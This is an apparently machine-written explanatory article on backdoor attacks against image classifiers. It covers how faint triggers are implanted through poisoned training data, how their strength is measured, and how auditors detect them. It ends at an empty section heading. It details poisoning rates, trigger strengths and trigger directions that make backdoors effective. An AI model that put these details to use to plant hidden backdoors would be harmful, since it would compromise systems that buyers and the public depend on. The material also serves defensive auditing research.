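# Low-power backdoor triggers in image classifiers and the audits that look for them

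## What a backdoor is and what an auditor can examine

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9 or types of traffic sign. Most are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network correctly labels most of a large set of example images. A backdoor is a hidden rule in the weights that makes the network assign images with a particular pattern or change, called the trigger, to a class the attacker chose beforehand. On ordinary images, a backdoored network is about as accurate as one without a backdoor. Some triggers are visible stickers, but low-power triggers change the image so little that a person may not notice them.

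An auditor here is anyone who has to decide whether a classifier contains a backdoor. The auditor could be a company that bought the model, a public agency, or a developer who downloaded the weights from an online repository.

### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the attack in *BadNets* with a toy example. The victim in their scenario is a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if it is accurate enough on held-out images. The task was MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, on which an ordinary network reached 99.5% accuracy. As the dishonest trainer, they copied randomly chosen training images, added a single bright pixel to the bottom right corner of each copy, gave each copy a false label and added the copies to the training set. They then trained the network on the mixture without changing its design,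 though in some runs they had to adjust settings such as the step size before training would converge.

They repeated this for all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. On clean images, the backdoored network's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the honestly trained network's, and in some runs it was slightly lower. On images with the bright pixel, the backdoored network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

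A second experiment used photographs of American traffic signs and three triggers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. Each of the three backdoored networks classified more than 90% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was comparable to that of an honestly trained network, as Gu and colleagues concluded, at 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% against 90.0%. But the network with the bomb backdoor classified only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs correctly, compared with 88.3% for the honestly trained network. A customer who has outsourced the training would not have an honestly trained copy with which to make this comparison.

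### How a trigger changes an image

Two formulas cover most of the triggers in this literature. The first describes patches and blends:

x′ = (1 − m)x + mt

Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and x′ is the same image with the trigger applied. The pattern t is an image of the same size. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the multiplication is done pixel by pixel. Where m is 0, the original pixel is unchanged; where m is 1, the pattern replaces it; values in between mix the two. A patch trigger has a mask of 1 over a small area and 0 elsewhere. The bright pixel in BadNets is the smallest possible patch. A blended trigger has a low value of m, called the trigger's opacity, over a wider area, often the whole image, so the pattern looks like a faint watermark.

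The second form is additive:

x′ = x + αv

In this case v is a fixed pattern of pixel changes, some upward and some downward, scaled so that its length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is 1. The number α, which is zero or more, sets how much of the pattern to add. Software then clips any pixel value that would leave the permitted range. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, use this form and call α the trigger strength. They distinguish the training strength, which the trigger has in the poisoned training examples, from the test strength, which it has when somebody later uses the backdoor. The two can differ. For example, a sticker on a real stop sign is limited in size, but the attacker can choose any strength for the training examples.

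An additive trigger makes the same change to every image, except where pixel values are clipped. A blend changes each pixel by m(t − x), where m is the opacity, t is the pattern's value and x is the image's value, so the same opacity can produce different amounts of change. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, blending in a plain white pattern at 10% opacity raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.1 and a grey one from 0.6 to 0.64, and leaves a white one unchanged.

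### The terms of an attack

The target class is the class to which the backdoor sends triggered images, and the source classes are those whose images the attacker wants to redirect. In an all-to-one attack, there is one target and every other class is a source. In a one-to-one attack, there is one target and one source. For example, the attacker may want stop signs with a sticker to be classified as speed-limit signs, and other signs with the same sticker to keep their class, but often they do not. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) note in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* that ordinary one-to-one poisoning also sends many triggered images from other classes to the target class.

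Gu and colleagues also built an all-to-all version, in which the bright pixel makes the network label each digit as the next one up. The network gave the attacker's label on more than 99% of triggered images, and its error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor. This kind of attack has no single target class for an auditor to find, though many audits assume there is one.

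The poisoning rate is the fraction of training examples that the attacker alters. If an attacker alters 500 images out of 50,000, the rate is 1%. In dirty-label poisoning, which BadNets uses, the attacker also changes the labels of those images, so a person looking through the data would find, for example, an 8 labelled as a 3. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct, so an auditor who checks the labels finds nothing wrong.

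Clean-label poisoning makes a trigger harder to implant, because the model can learn each image's label from its content without using the trigger. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes early experiments in which the attacker had to alter more than 30% of the target class, and more than 40% for a good success rate. Percentages of one class must be converted to percentages of the whole data set before they can be compared with poisoning rates from other papers. In a data set of ten equal classes, for example, 30% of one class is a poisoning rate of 3%.

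The poisoning rate is separate from the size of the change to the pixels. Li and colleagues also cite an attack on face recognition in which 50 poisoned examples in a training set of 600,000 were enough, a rate below 0.01%, with a trigger as conspicuous as a pair of glasses. A small change to the pixels can still have a noticeable effect inside the network. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their digit classifier that appeared to only detect the trigger, even when it was one pixel out of 784.

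The attack success rate, which measures whether the backdoor works, is the share of triggered images from the source classes that the model assigns to the target class. Some papers calculate it differently. In *DeBackdoor*, for example, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) include images of the target class and point out that this hardly matters when the rate is near 100%. It can matter for a weak trigger. With ten equally sized classes and an otherwise accurate model, a trigger that has no effect would score about 10%, because the model already assigns the target-class images to the target class. A trigger that redirects 60% of the images from the other nine classes would score 64%.

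### Why a test on clean images cannot reveal a backdoor

Suppose digit classifier A has no backdoor and is 99.5% accurate. Classifier B gives the same answers as A, except that it always answers 7 when the bottom right pixel is bright. Gu and colleagues checked that this pixel is dark in the original MNIST images, so A and B give the same answers and get the same score on any clean test set, however large. An auditor therefore can't tell from the score which classifier she has.

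In real backdoored networks, unlike in B, the poisoned examples slightly change the answers on ordinary images. But the change in the MNIST runs was at most 0.17 points and went in both directions, so an auditor could easily attribute it to chance variation in training.

With B, the auditor could succeed by brute force. She would take a few test images, light up each of the 784 pixels in turn, and see the answers change to 7 when she reached the corner. This works only because she has guessed that the trigger is a single pixel. If it could be any black-and-white pattern on the same grid, there would be about 10^236 candidates. Popovic and colleagues note that trying every possible trigger is usually infeasible, which is why audits rely on guided searches or other signs of a backdoor.

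### What the auditor holds

How much an auditor can do depends on what she has access to. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019) distinguishes three situations, and *Model X-ray* (2024) makes much the same distinctions.

An auditor who holds the training data can look for the poisoned examples. A common method is to train a network on the suspect data and record how one of its last layers represents each example. If the examples labelled as one class fall into two separate groups, the smaller group may consist of triggered images from other classes, and the auditor can delete it and retrain. Usually only those who train the model have this data, as *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) observes. Even they can miss a backdoor that was not introduced through the data.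 *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks that edit a trained model's weights and so leave no poisoned examples in the training set.

A buyer, a phone app user, or the owner of an old system whose training data nobody kept typically has only the trained model and a few clean images, so any evidence of a backdoor has to come from the model's weights. The images do not have to come from the training set. Xiang and colleagues give the example of two databases of dog breeds, one used to train the classifier and the other used by the auditor. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the auditor does not know whether there was an attack or what the trigger looks like, and that she has no backdoor-free network for the same task on which to calibrate her test.

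The auditor can run as many altered images through the model as she likes. If she has the weights, she can also compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to push an image towards a chosen class. Popovic and colleagues study the harder case, in which the model is a sealed program or an online service and she sees only its outputs. In either case she can decide whether the model has a backdoor before anyone relies on it. If the audit succeeds, she may also identify the target class and recover an approximate copy of the trigger. When an audit detects a backdoor, Xiang and colleagues advise discarding the model and getting another from a more trustworthy source, because there will generally be too few clean images to retrain the original.

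The third possibility is to watch inputs as they arrive at a working system. The auditor may see the real trigger if the attacker uses it. She can then block the input, raise an alarm and perhaps find out who sent it. But the check delays every classification, and each false alarm affects a legitimate user. It also can't find anything until an attack begins. Popovic and colleagues reject the approach for safety-critical systems for this reason, since a developer cannot wait for the first victim. It does combine well with an earlier audit, because an auditor who has reconstructed a trigger from the model can then screen inputs for it, as Xiang and colleagues suggest.

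### Trigger-aware audits

In a trigger-aware audit, the auditor assumes that a trigger may exist and tests each class as its possible target, rather than measuring only ordinary accuracy. The term is not standard, and researchers instead use "post-training detection", "backdoor scanning" or "trigger inversion", which differ slightly in meaning. Post-training detection is done after the model has been trained, by an auditor who lacks the training data. Trigger inversion is one technique, which uses optimisation to search for a small input change that sends many images to a given class. Both terms are current and appear in the title of *CSO-LLM* (2026), which deals with language models.

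Yang and colleagues describe a procedure that many post-training audits share. For each class, the auditor computes a detection statistic, such as the size of the smallest change that makes the model assign most images from other classes to this one. She then looks for a class whose statistic lies far from all the rest. If she finds one, she flags the model and names that class as the likely target. She compares the model's classes with each other because she has no network known to be free of backdoors that would show her what a normal value is. Xiang and colleagues run a separate search for each ordered pair of source and target classes, which takes 90 searches for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred.

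An outlier does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. Some classes resemble each other, and a small change to an image may be enough to move it from one to the other even in a network with no planted backdoor. Xiang and colleagues therefore add a correction for pairs that the network already confuses. Popovic and colleagues see less need to separate planted backdoors from accidental ones. They argue that if a trigger redirects nearly all images, the model has a backdoor vulnerability, whether by design or by accident. The disagreement affects how to interpret an audit's false positive rate, the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. A clean model with an accidental weak spot counts as a false positive, though a developer about to install it in a car might well want the warning.

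## How a trigger's strength is measured and what weakening it costs

Researchers measure how much a trigger changes an image in several ways, which can give different answers about which of two triggers is weaker. All of these measures start from the difference d = x′ − x between the triggered image x′ and the original x. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, assumed here to run from 0 to 1, so d is a list of 3,072 numbers.

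### Norms and opacity

The L0 size of a trigger is the number of pixels it changes, by however little. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value. The L2 size is the length of d:

‖d‖₂ = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₃₀₇₂²)

The square of the L2 size of the change d is its total energy. For an additive trigger, the L2 size is the strength α, unless clipping reduces it. Opacity is a setting of the trigger, not a property of d. At 10% opacity, no pixel value changes by more than 0.1, but the actual change depends on the image.

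The measure a paper reports tends to depend on the kind of trigger. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2019) notes that earlier work limits the L0 size of triggers that change one or a few pixels, and the L-infinity or L2 size of other faint patterns. For patches, some authors give the share of the image covered. *SoK* (2023), a comparison of trigger characteristics, lists patches of 1% and 6%, which would be about 10 and 61 pixels of a 32×32 image. This share doesn't measure how much the patch changes the pixels underneath.

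Three small triggers show how far the measures diverge:

| Trigger | Pixels changed (L0) | Largest change (L-infinity) | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 patch, every value changed by 0.144 | 4 | 0.144 | 0.50 |
| One pixel, each channel changed by 0.29 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Chessboard, every other pixel brightened by 3/255 | 512 | 0.012 | 0.46 |

The patch changes 12 values (four pixels in three colours), so its L2 size is √12 × 0.144, or about 0.50. The single pixel's L2 size is √3 × 0.29, also about 0.50, and the chessboard's is √1,536 × 3/255, or about 0.46, so the three are nearly equal by this measure. By L0, the single pixel is the weakest and the chessboard is 512 times as strong. By L-infinity, the order reverses, and the single pixel is about 25 times as strong as the chessboard. Calling a trigger "low-power" therefore means little without naming the measure.

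These sizes are typical of real experiments. Flynn and colleagues use this patch at test time, with an L2 size of 0.5. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* includes a chessboard pattern of 2/255, another pattern of 3/255, and others with changes of 70/255 to 96/255.

Even when a paper names its measure, readers need the pixel scale and image size to compare trigger strengths. The patch's L2 size is 0.50 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but 127 if they run from 0 to 255. The 3/255 chessboard has an L2 size of 3.2 on a 224×224 image, seven times its size on a 32×32 image, though the largest change to any pixel is the same.

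### Warps and reduced colours

A warping trigger bends the image slightly, as if it were printed on rubber and pulled. Suppose the left half of a 32×32 picture is white and the right half black, and the warp moves the boundary by one pixel. That changes 32 pixels from one extreme to the other in all three color channels, so the L-infinity size is 1, the maximum, and the L2 size is √96, or 9.8. This is nearly twenty times the L2 size of the triggers in the table, but a viewer sees the boundary in practically the same place. The norm also depends on the picture as well as the trigger, since the same warp changes nothing in a picture of a plain blue sky.

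A colour-quantisation trigger reduces the number of shades in an image. Going from 256 levels per channel to 32 evenly spaced ones moves no value by more than about 4/255, which caps the trigger's L-infinity size. But the change within that limit depends on how far each value lies from a permitted level. An image that already uses only those levels does not change, while a smooth sky may break into visible bands. An auditor can average the L2 size over many images, but for both kinds of trigger she also needs the setting that produced the change, such as the number of levels.

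### Weakening a trigger that works

In *A4O*, Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025) applied what they call the Backdoor Trigger's Magnitude test to three triggers (a warp, a blend and a filter that sharpens the image) on a Pre-act ResNet, a common type of image network. For the blend, magnitude means opacity. For the warp, it means both the size of the grid that controls the bending and the strength of the bending. They started each trigger at the default strength from its original paper, divided it by increasingly large whole numbers, and recorded the attack success rate until it fell below 90%. For all three triggers, the success rate declined as the magnitude did, and it dropped severely once the magnitude became very small.

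Each kind of trigger was also tested on its own at reduced strength. On CIFAR-10, the weakened warp still succeeded 90.7% of the time and the weakened sharpening filter 93.8%. A noise pattern at 0.5% opacity succeeded only 10.6% of the time, close to the 10% that a trigger with no effect can score on ten classes. But at the same opacity it succeeded 99.6% of the time on CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, so the opacity a trigger needs depends on the data set.

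Vu and colleagues' description of the magnitude test is ambiguous. Their text describes one model, trained with the trigger at full strength, but their formula also makes the model depend on the reduced strength, as if they had trained a new one at every step. If they used one fixed model, the curve shows how much of the trigger that model needs, but if they trained a new model each time, it shows how weak a trigger can be and still be learned.

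Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) give a cleaner example with a fixed model in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*. Their trigger was a 3×3 square of black and grey pixels (values 0 and 128 on the 0 to 255 scale), which they implanted in two standard networks trained on CIFAR-10. With the original square, the backdoor worked every time. They then varied the grey value at test time only. Raising it made no significant difference, but lowering it sharply reduced the success rate.

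Lowering the grey value to 0 leaves a solid black square. On a white background, that square is a larger change than the original patch by L2, because the formerly grey pixels are now twice as far from white. Success fell anyway, so a smaller change to the image does not explain the drop. The network was apparently responding to the contrast inside the square. Weakening a patch to nothing requires lowering its opacity.

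In *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) retrained the classifier at each trigger strength. Their trigger brightened a single pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by between 0.15 and 0.40 in each channel. They describe the attack success rate as quite high even at 0.15, an L2 size of only 0.26. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), which covers the same kind of experiment, notes that the number of poisoned images stays at 1,000 throughout. With 50,000 clean training images, that is a poisoning rate of about 2% at every strength, so the experiment changes the trigger's size without changing the share of poisoned data. It does not vary the trigger's strength in training and at test time separately, although the best strength for the attacker may differ between the two.

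### Testing a suspected trigger at several doses

An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can draw the same curve for it by testing it at several strengths. She might have found the trigger through trigger inversion, or noticed an odd mark on an image that the model misclassified. The papers cited above do not propose this audit, which is an inference from their experiments.

She would take clean images that the model classifies correctly, excluding any from the suspected target class and any used to find the suspected trigger. She would apply the trigger at, say, zero, an eighth, a quarter, half and all of its estimated strength, and record the share of images the model assigns to the target class at each level. If the suspected trigger is close to a real one, that share should start near zero, climb steeply and level off near 100%.

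*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American government research programme on backdoor detection, notes that a similar but not identical trigger can still activate a backdoor. Xiang and colleagues saw an extreme case with their single-pixel trigger, where changing a nearby pixel in the opposite direction also activated the backdoor with very high probability. It would therefore be sensible to try negative doses of a trigger as well as positive ones.

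A steep curve alone proves little, because any disturbance in that part of the image might push the model towards the same class. An auditor can control for this by testing random patches that cover the same pixels and have the same L2 norm as the suspect patch at each dose. If the suspect patch were just another random patch, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of redirecting more images than any of 99 such controls.

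Trigger inversion finds a suspected trigger by searching for a change that redirects as many images as possible, and even in a model with no backdoor, this search can find a change that redirects more images than random noise does. Comparing the suspected trigger with random patches therefore rules out only a general sensitivity to disturbance. A fairer comparison is to run the same search for every other class and compare the resulting curves at equal strength.

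Real image content can also outperform the random control. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a related check on incoming images, which finds the small region that most influences the model's answer, pastes it onto clean images and tests whether the answers change. The paper criticises an earlier method, NEO, for setting its alarm threshold with randomly chosen regions, because the influential part of an innocent image can exceed that threshold too. A dog's face pasted onto a picture of a lorry may well produce the answer "dog". The auditor therefore needs another control for a suspected patch, made of pieces cut from genuine images of the target class and applied at the same opacities. She would expect a piece of dog to work only when fairly opaque, and a low-power trigger to work while still faint.

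### How a weak trigger gets lost

The falling curve also shows that a fainter trigger leaves the attacker less margin. A trigger twice as strong as it needs to be can lose half its strength and still work, but one that is barely strong enough has no such room. This margin matters because images usually pass through several steps before they reach a classifier, and many of those steps weaken fine detail.

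Suppose software blurs each of the three triggers in the table by replacing every pixel with the average of a 2×2 block, and the trigger is away from the image's edge. The single pixel spreads over four pixels at a quarter of its strength, so its L2 size falls from 0.50 to 0.25. The patch keeps more of its strength, and its L2 size falls to 0.37. The chessboard pattern disappears because every block contains two brightened pixels and two unchanged ones. This leaves a uniform brightening of 1.5/255, which still has an L2 size of 0.33. Shrinking an image also averages neighbouring pixels, so it has much the same effect.

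Saving the image can also weaken the trigger. An ordinary image file has 256 levels per channel, and a blend at 0.5% opacity changes a value by at most 1.3 levels. When the software rounds to the nearest level, the blend has no effect at any pixel where the pattern and the image differ by less than about 39% of the full range. JPEG compression rounds the finest alternations between light and dark most coarsely, so it would probably remove most of a chessboard pattern that alternates at every pixel. This is an inference from how JPEG works, not a result from testing a backdoored model.

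A trigger on a physical object must also work after being printed and photographed. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign, where the camera's distance and angle affect the picture and the lighting can destroy a subtle trigger. If the light on the sign halves, so does the difference between the trigger and its background, and a change of 0.144 becomes 0.072. If the distance doubles, a 2×2 patch shrinks to one pixel. Xiang and colleagues therefore consider small additive triggers better suited to digital attacks than to physical ones.

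Most of the measurements, however, concern triggers that are fixed in place and not especially faint. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, define a trigger's robustness to a transformation as the attack success rate after the transformation is applied. In the 2021 version of the study, Li and colleagues shrank each image by two pixels and randomly padded it back to full size. On one of their networks, this cut the success rate of the black and grey square from 100% to 22.7%, and of a blended trigger from 100% to 40.8%. Shrinking by four pixels left both below 2%. They also printed some triggered images and photographed them from near and far, and the ordinary backdoor failed on the photographs. The sample was small, and a backdoor trained to tolerate such changes succeeded on the same test, so an auditor cannot rely on photographing an image to disable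 its trigger.

The clearest evidence that position matters separately from strength comes from a plainly visible butterfly that Xiang and colleagues put in the bottom left corner of every poisoned training image. The butterfly worked on 99.7% of test images when it was in that corner, 47.8% when they moved it up by one row, 14.4% when they moved it right by one column, and 4.1% when they placed it randomly. When its position had varied during training, it worked on 98.0% of test images with random placement. The far fainter single-pixel trigger, by contrast, did not have to stay in exactly the same place. Abbasi and colleagues also report that even obvious physical triggers, such as sunglasses and T-shirts, are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. The dose-response curves and the arithmetic suggest that faint triggers have less strength to lose, but none of these experiments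 compares a faint and a strong version of the same trigger through the same camera.

### Hidden from people and hidden from detectors

Xiang and colleagues usually call a trigger "imperceptible" when its norm is limited. The norm measures changes in pixel values, not whether people notice them, and a warp can have a large norm yet go unnoticed. Neither a small norm nor invisibility to people determines whether an audit will detect a trigger.

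The same paper includes nine backdoors triggered by visible objects that looked natural in the scene. Neural Cleanse, an early audit that looks for a class with an unusually small trigger, missed seven of them, including those triggered by a rainbow and a pair of sunglasses. This was partly because each attack had only one source class, while Neural Cleanse assumes that every class except the target is a source.

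By contrast, a person looking through the training images could easily overlook the single bright pixel, but a check that blurs the images caught more than 96% of the poisoned ones at every strength Xiang and colleagues tried. Blurring weakens the pixel, so the model again classifies the aeroplane as an aeroplane. A group of training images whose classifications change together in this way stands out from the clean ones.

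## Why a network can learn a weak trigger

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the training examples, and a poisoned example counts as an error until the network gives it the attacker's label. In dirty-label poisoning, only the trigger distinguishes a poisoned picture of a stop sign from a clean one, so the network can remove these errors by letting the trigger strongly influence its answer. How easily it can do so depends partly on the trigger's size and partly on how much clean images already vary in the same way.

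### Three factors

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) proves limits on how well a poisoned model can perform when there are two classes. The attacker selects each training example with a fixed probability (the poisoning rate), adds the same trigger to each selected example and labels that example as the target class. A 32×32 colour image is a point in 3,072 dimensions, and the trigger moves that point by a distance equal to the trigger's L2 size, in a direction set by its pattern. The backdoor's success depends on the poisoning rate, the size and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data.

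The theory's upper bound on the model's error on triggered images is the sum of two terms. The first is the model's error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, divided by the poisoning rate. A rate of 5% multiplies that error by 20, and a rate of 1% multiplies it by 100, because a model can get every poisoned example wrong and still do well on the mixture. For clean images, the bound divides the same error by the share of clean data, so 5% poisoning raises it by only about 5%. More training data usually shrinks the first term.

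The second term measures how much clean and triggered images overlap, and more data does not shrink it. It depends on the share of clean images that lie more than a quarter of the trigger's length from their class average, measured along the trigger's direction. Suppose the trigger has length 1 and clean images follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) in that direction. If their standard deviation is 1, about 80% of them lie farther out than 0.25, and the trigger looks like ordinary variation. If it is 0.1, only about 1.2% do, and the same trigger stands out. For Gaussian data, a trigger of a given size is therefore most effective in the direction where clean images have the smallest standard deviation.

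### How small a trigger can be

Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's errors on clean and triggered images both shrink at least as fast as an honest model's error on clean images. This standard gets stricter as the honest model improves. But Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that an attack can meet it even if the poisoned model's error on triggered images is always many times the honest model's error.

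If clean images are Gaussian and vary at least a little in every direction, the size of the smallest successful trigger is proportional to √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples. Increasing n from a thousand to a million doubles ln n, so the trigger must be about 41% larger.

The result is different if clean images do not vary at all in some direction. The images then lie in a subspace, and moving one off it in that direction by any amount puts it where there are no clean images. The overlap term is zero, so any trigger in that direction succeeds, however small. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixel that Gu and colleagues brightened is dark in every clean image, so any brightness there marks an image as poisoned.

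"Arbitrarily small" is a mathematical limit that assumes a model flexible enough to draw any distinction, however fine, and a training set that keeps growing. In an ordinary image file, the smallest possible change to a pixel value is also 1/255 of its full range.

Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so some patterns hardly vary from one photograph to the next, even though few individual pixels are constant. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. The variance is 1.95 in the direction that brightens both and 0.05 in the direction that brightens one and darkens the other, which is 39 times smaller. The theory therefore suggests that a model could learn a faint chessboard pattern more easily than a uniform brightening with the same L2 norm.

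Wang and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic points in two dimensions. The class averages were 6 units apart horizontally, and the points had a variance of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. They poisoned 20% of 100 training points, with triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 at five angles, and repeated each run 20 times. Longer triggers reduced error on both clean and triggered points, and vertical triggers gave the lowest error on triggered points. But the vertical direction is also perpendicular to the line between the class averages, so the experiment cannot show how much of the advantage comes from the low variance.

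They also implanted a square patch in a CIFAR-10 network. At a pixel value of 15 out of 255, the backdoor worked on 87% of triggered images, and at 30 it worked on 99%. Accuracy on clean images also rose from 90% to 93%. In these experiments, as in the theory, the trigger has the same strength in training and at test time.

### When training and test strengths differ

Flynn and colleagues study an attacker who can choose any training strength α when the test strength is fixed. Their theory also has two classes. Clean examples of the target class are centered on μ and those of the source class on −μ, with the same Gaussian spread. The attacker takes a fraction φ of the training set, all from the source class, adds a trigger of strength α in direction v to each example, and changes the labels to the target class.

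The classifier is linear. It multiplies each number in the image by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and chooses the target class if the score is positive. Training finds the weights that minimise the error plus a penalty on large weights, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. With the squared loss, the error is smallest when examples labelled as the target class score exactly 1 and the others exactly −1.

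Two numbers describe what such a classifier has learned. Its alignment with the class mean, h_μ, is the score it gives to an average clean image of the target class. An average source image scores −h_μ. Its alignment with the trigger, h_v, is the amount by which one unit of trigger strength raises the score. At test time, a triggered source image therefore has an average score of

α_test h_v − h_μ

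and the backdoor works when an image's score is positive. The attack success rate depends on this average divided by the spread of the scores.

For the squared loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that

h_v(α) = A_v α / (B + Cα²)

to a close approximation when there are many training examples and each consists of many numbers. The proof assumes that the trigger's direction has almost no overlap with the difference between the classes. This is reasonable for most triggers, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

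The constants are simplest when the class mean and the trigger lie along separate principal directions of the clean data, meaning patterns whose amounts are uncorrelated from one image to the next:

A_v = τφ(λ + τu + 2τ(1 − φ)m)

B = (λ + τs)(λ + τu + τm)

C = τφ(λ + τu + τ(1 − φ)m)

Here m is the squared length of μ, u is the variance of clean images along μ, and s is their variance along the trigger. The number τ comes from an equation involving λ, the spread of the clean data, and the ratio of numbers per image to training examples. It does not depend on α, and it approaches 1 when there are far more examples than numbers per image.

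The curve rises to a peak of A_v/(2√(BC)) at α² = B/C and then falls. Since s appears only in B, a lower variance along the trigger makes the peak higher and moves it to a weaker training strength.

### A worked example

Let τ = 1, λ = 0.1, φ = 0.05, m = 1 and u = 1. The full theory would calculate τ, but we fix it here to simplify the illustration. Then A_v = 0.15, C = 0.1025 and B = 2.1 × (0.1 + s). Reducing the trigger-direction variance from 1 to 0.1 moves the peak from α ≈ 4.7 to α ≈ 2.0 and raises its height from 0.15 to 0.36.

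| Training strength α | h_v with variance 1 | h_v with variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

In the low-variance direction, a training strength of only 0.5 gives the trigger more influence than any training strength can give it in the other direction.

The difference also affects the strength needed at test time. The backdoor redirects half of the source images when α_test h_v equals h_μ. This takes a test strength of about 1.2 for the low-variance trigger and about 2.9 for the other, each at its best training strength. If the attacker trains with the low-variance trigger at strength 20, the required test strength rises to about 6.4. The trigger would then usually fail at a test strength of 2, although it would have worked well at that strength on a model trained at strength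 2.

### Why the curve rises and falls

When the training strength α is near zero, a poisoned example looks like an ordinary source image with the wrong label, and no set of weights can separate the two. As α grows, the trigger becomes more useful for telling them apart, and the classifier gives it more weight. But this weight also adds noise to the scores of clean images, because they vary naturally along v. If they vary little in that direction, the classifier can give the trigger a large weight while adding little noise.

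A strong trigger needs only a small weight. The average score of a poisoned training image is αh_v − h_μ, and training pushes it towards 1. In the example, as α grows, αh_v approaches 1.46 and h_μ approaches 0.46, so the average score approaches 1. Since αh_v levels off while α keeps growing, h_v must fall. A larger weight would raise the penalty on weights, and it would also raise the error by pushing the poisoned images' scores above 1.

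The logistic loss, a more common choice for classifiers, does not penalise scores above 1. Flynn and colleagues prove that the alignment with the trigger still peaks at a finite strength and then falls towards zero. This happens because an example that the classifier already gets right by a wide margin has almost no further effect on the weights.

This result fits the earlier finding that larger triggers work better. When the training and test strengths are equal, the trigger adds αh_v to the score, and this product keeps rising with α even after h_v starts to fall. Training with a stronger trigger weakens the attack only when the attacker cannot use the same strength at test time.

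The formula also shows that a trigger in a linear classifier can be arbitrarily small only if the penalty on weights is too. Suppose clean images do not vary along v, so s = 0, and the training and test strengths are equal. With λ = 0.1, the trigger still needs a strength of about 0.94 to redirect half of the source images, because the penalty limits the weight the classifier can give the trigger. Reducing λ to 0.001 lowers the required strength to about 0.10.

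In the low-variance example, raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 20% increases h_v from 0.17 to 0.52 at a training strength of 0.5, so an attacker can compensate for a weak trigger by poisoning more examples. At a training strength of 20, the same change in rate lowers h_v very slightly. At any strength, more poisoning reduces the alignment with the class mean, which tends to reduce accuracy on clean images.

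Stronger training triggers, by contrast, improve accuracy on clean images. Weakly triggered examples act like mislabelled source images and reduce the alignment with the class mean, while strongly triggered ones are easy to separate and interfere less. A classifier trained on limited data also has random errors in its weights, which add noise to its scores. A larger h_μ makes the useful part of the score larger relative to this noise. Flynn and colleagues calculate that the noise accounts for 19.7% of the variance in the scores of a linear classifier of aeroplanes and cars. A very weak training trigger may therefore reduce accuracy on clean images.

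### Experiments on photographs

Flynn and colleagues tested these predictions on two CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes and cars, with about 9,600 training images and 2,400 test images. They poisoned 5% of the training images, all aeroplanes, by adding a 2×2 patch in the top left corner and labelling them as cars. They tried 20 training strengths between 0 and 1.5, always with a test strength of 0.5, and repeated the experiment 25 times with different random data splits. At a strength of 1.5, the patch changes each of its 12 values by 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1.

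They first trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, on the photographs and on synthetic data with the same averages, variances and correlations. Clean accuracy rose steadily with training strength, while alignment with the trigger rose to a peak and then fell. The curves for the photographs, the synthetic data and the theory agreed closely, so the Gaussian assumption introduced little error here.

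They then trained ResNet-18, a nonlinear 18-layer image network that the theory does not cover. The curves had the same shape. Clean accuracy increased with the training strength, and the attack success rate peaked at a finite strength and then declined. They also replaced the patch with each of 20 principal directions of the clean images in turn, from the least variable to the most variable, with both strengths set to 0.5. The attack was most effective in the low-variance directions. The trigger's size and the poisoning rate were the same each time, so this is the most direct evidence that the trigger's direction matters separately from both.

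*Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* also finds that, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained at the best single trigger opacity succeeded only 10.61% of the time at its worst test opacity.

### How few poisoned examples can be enough

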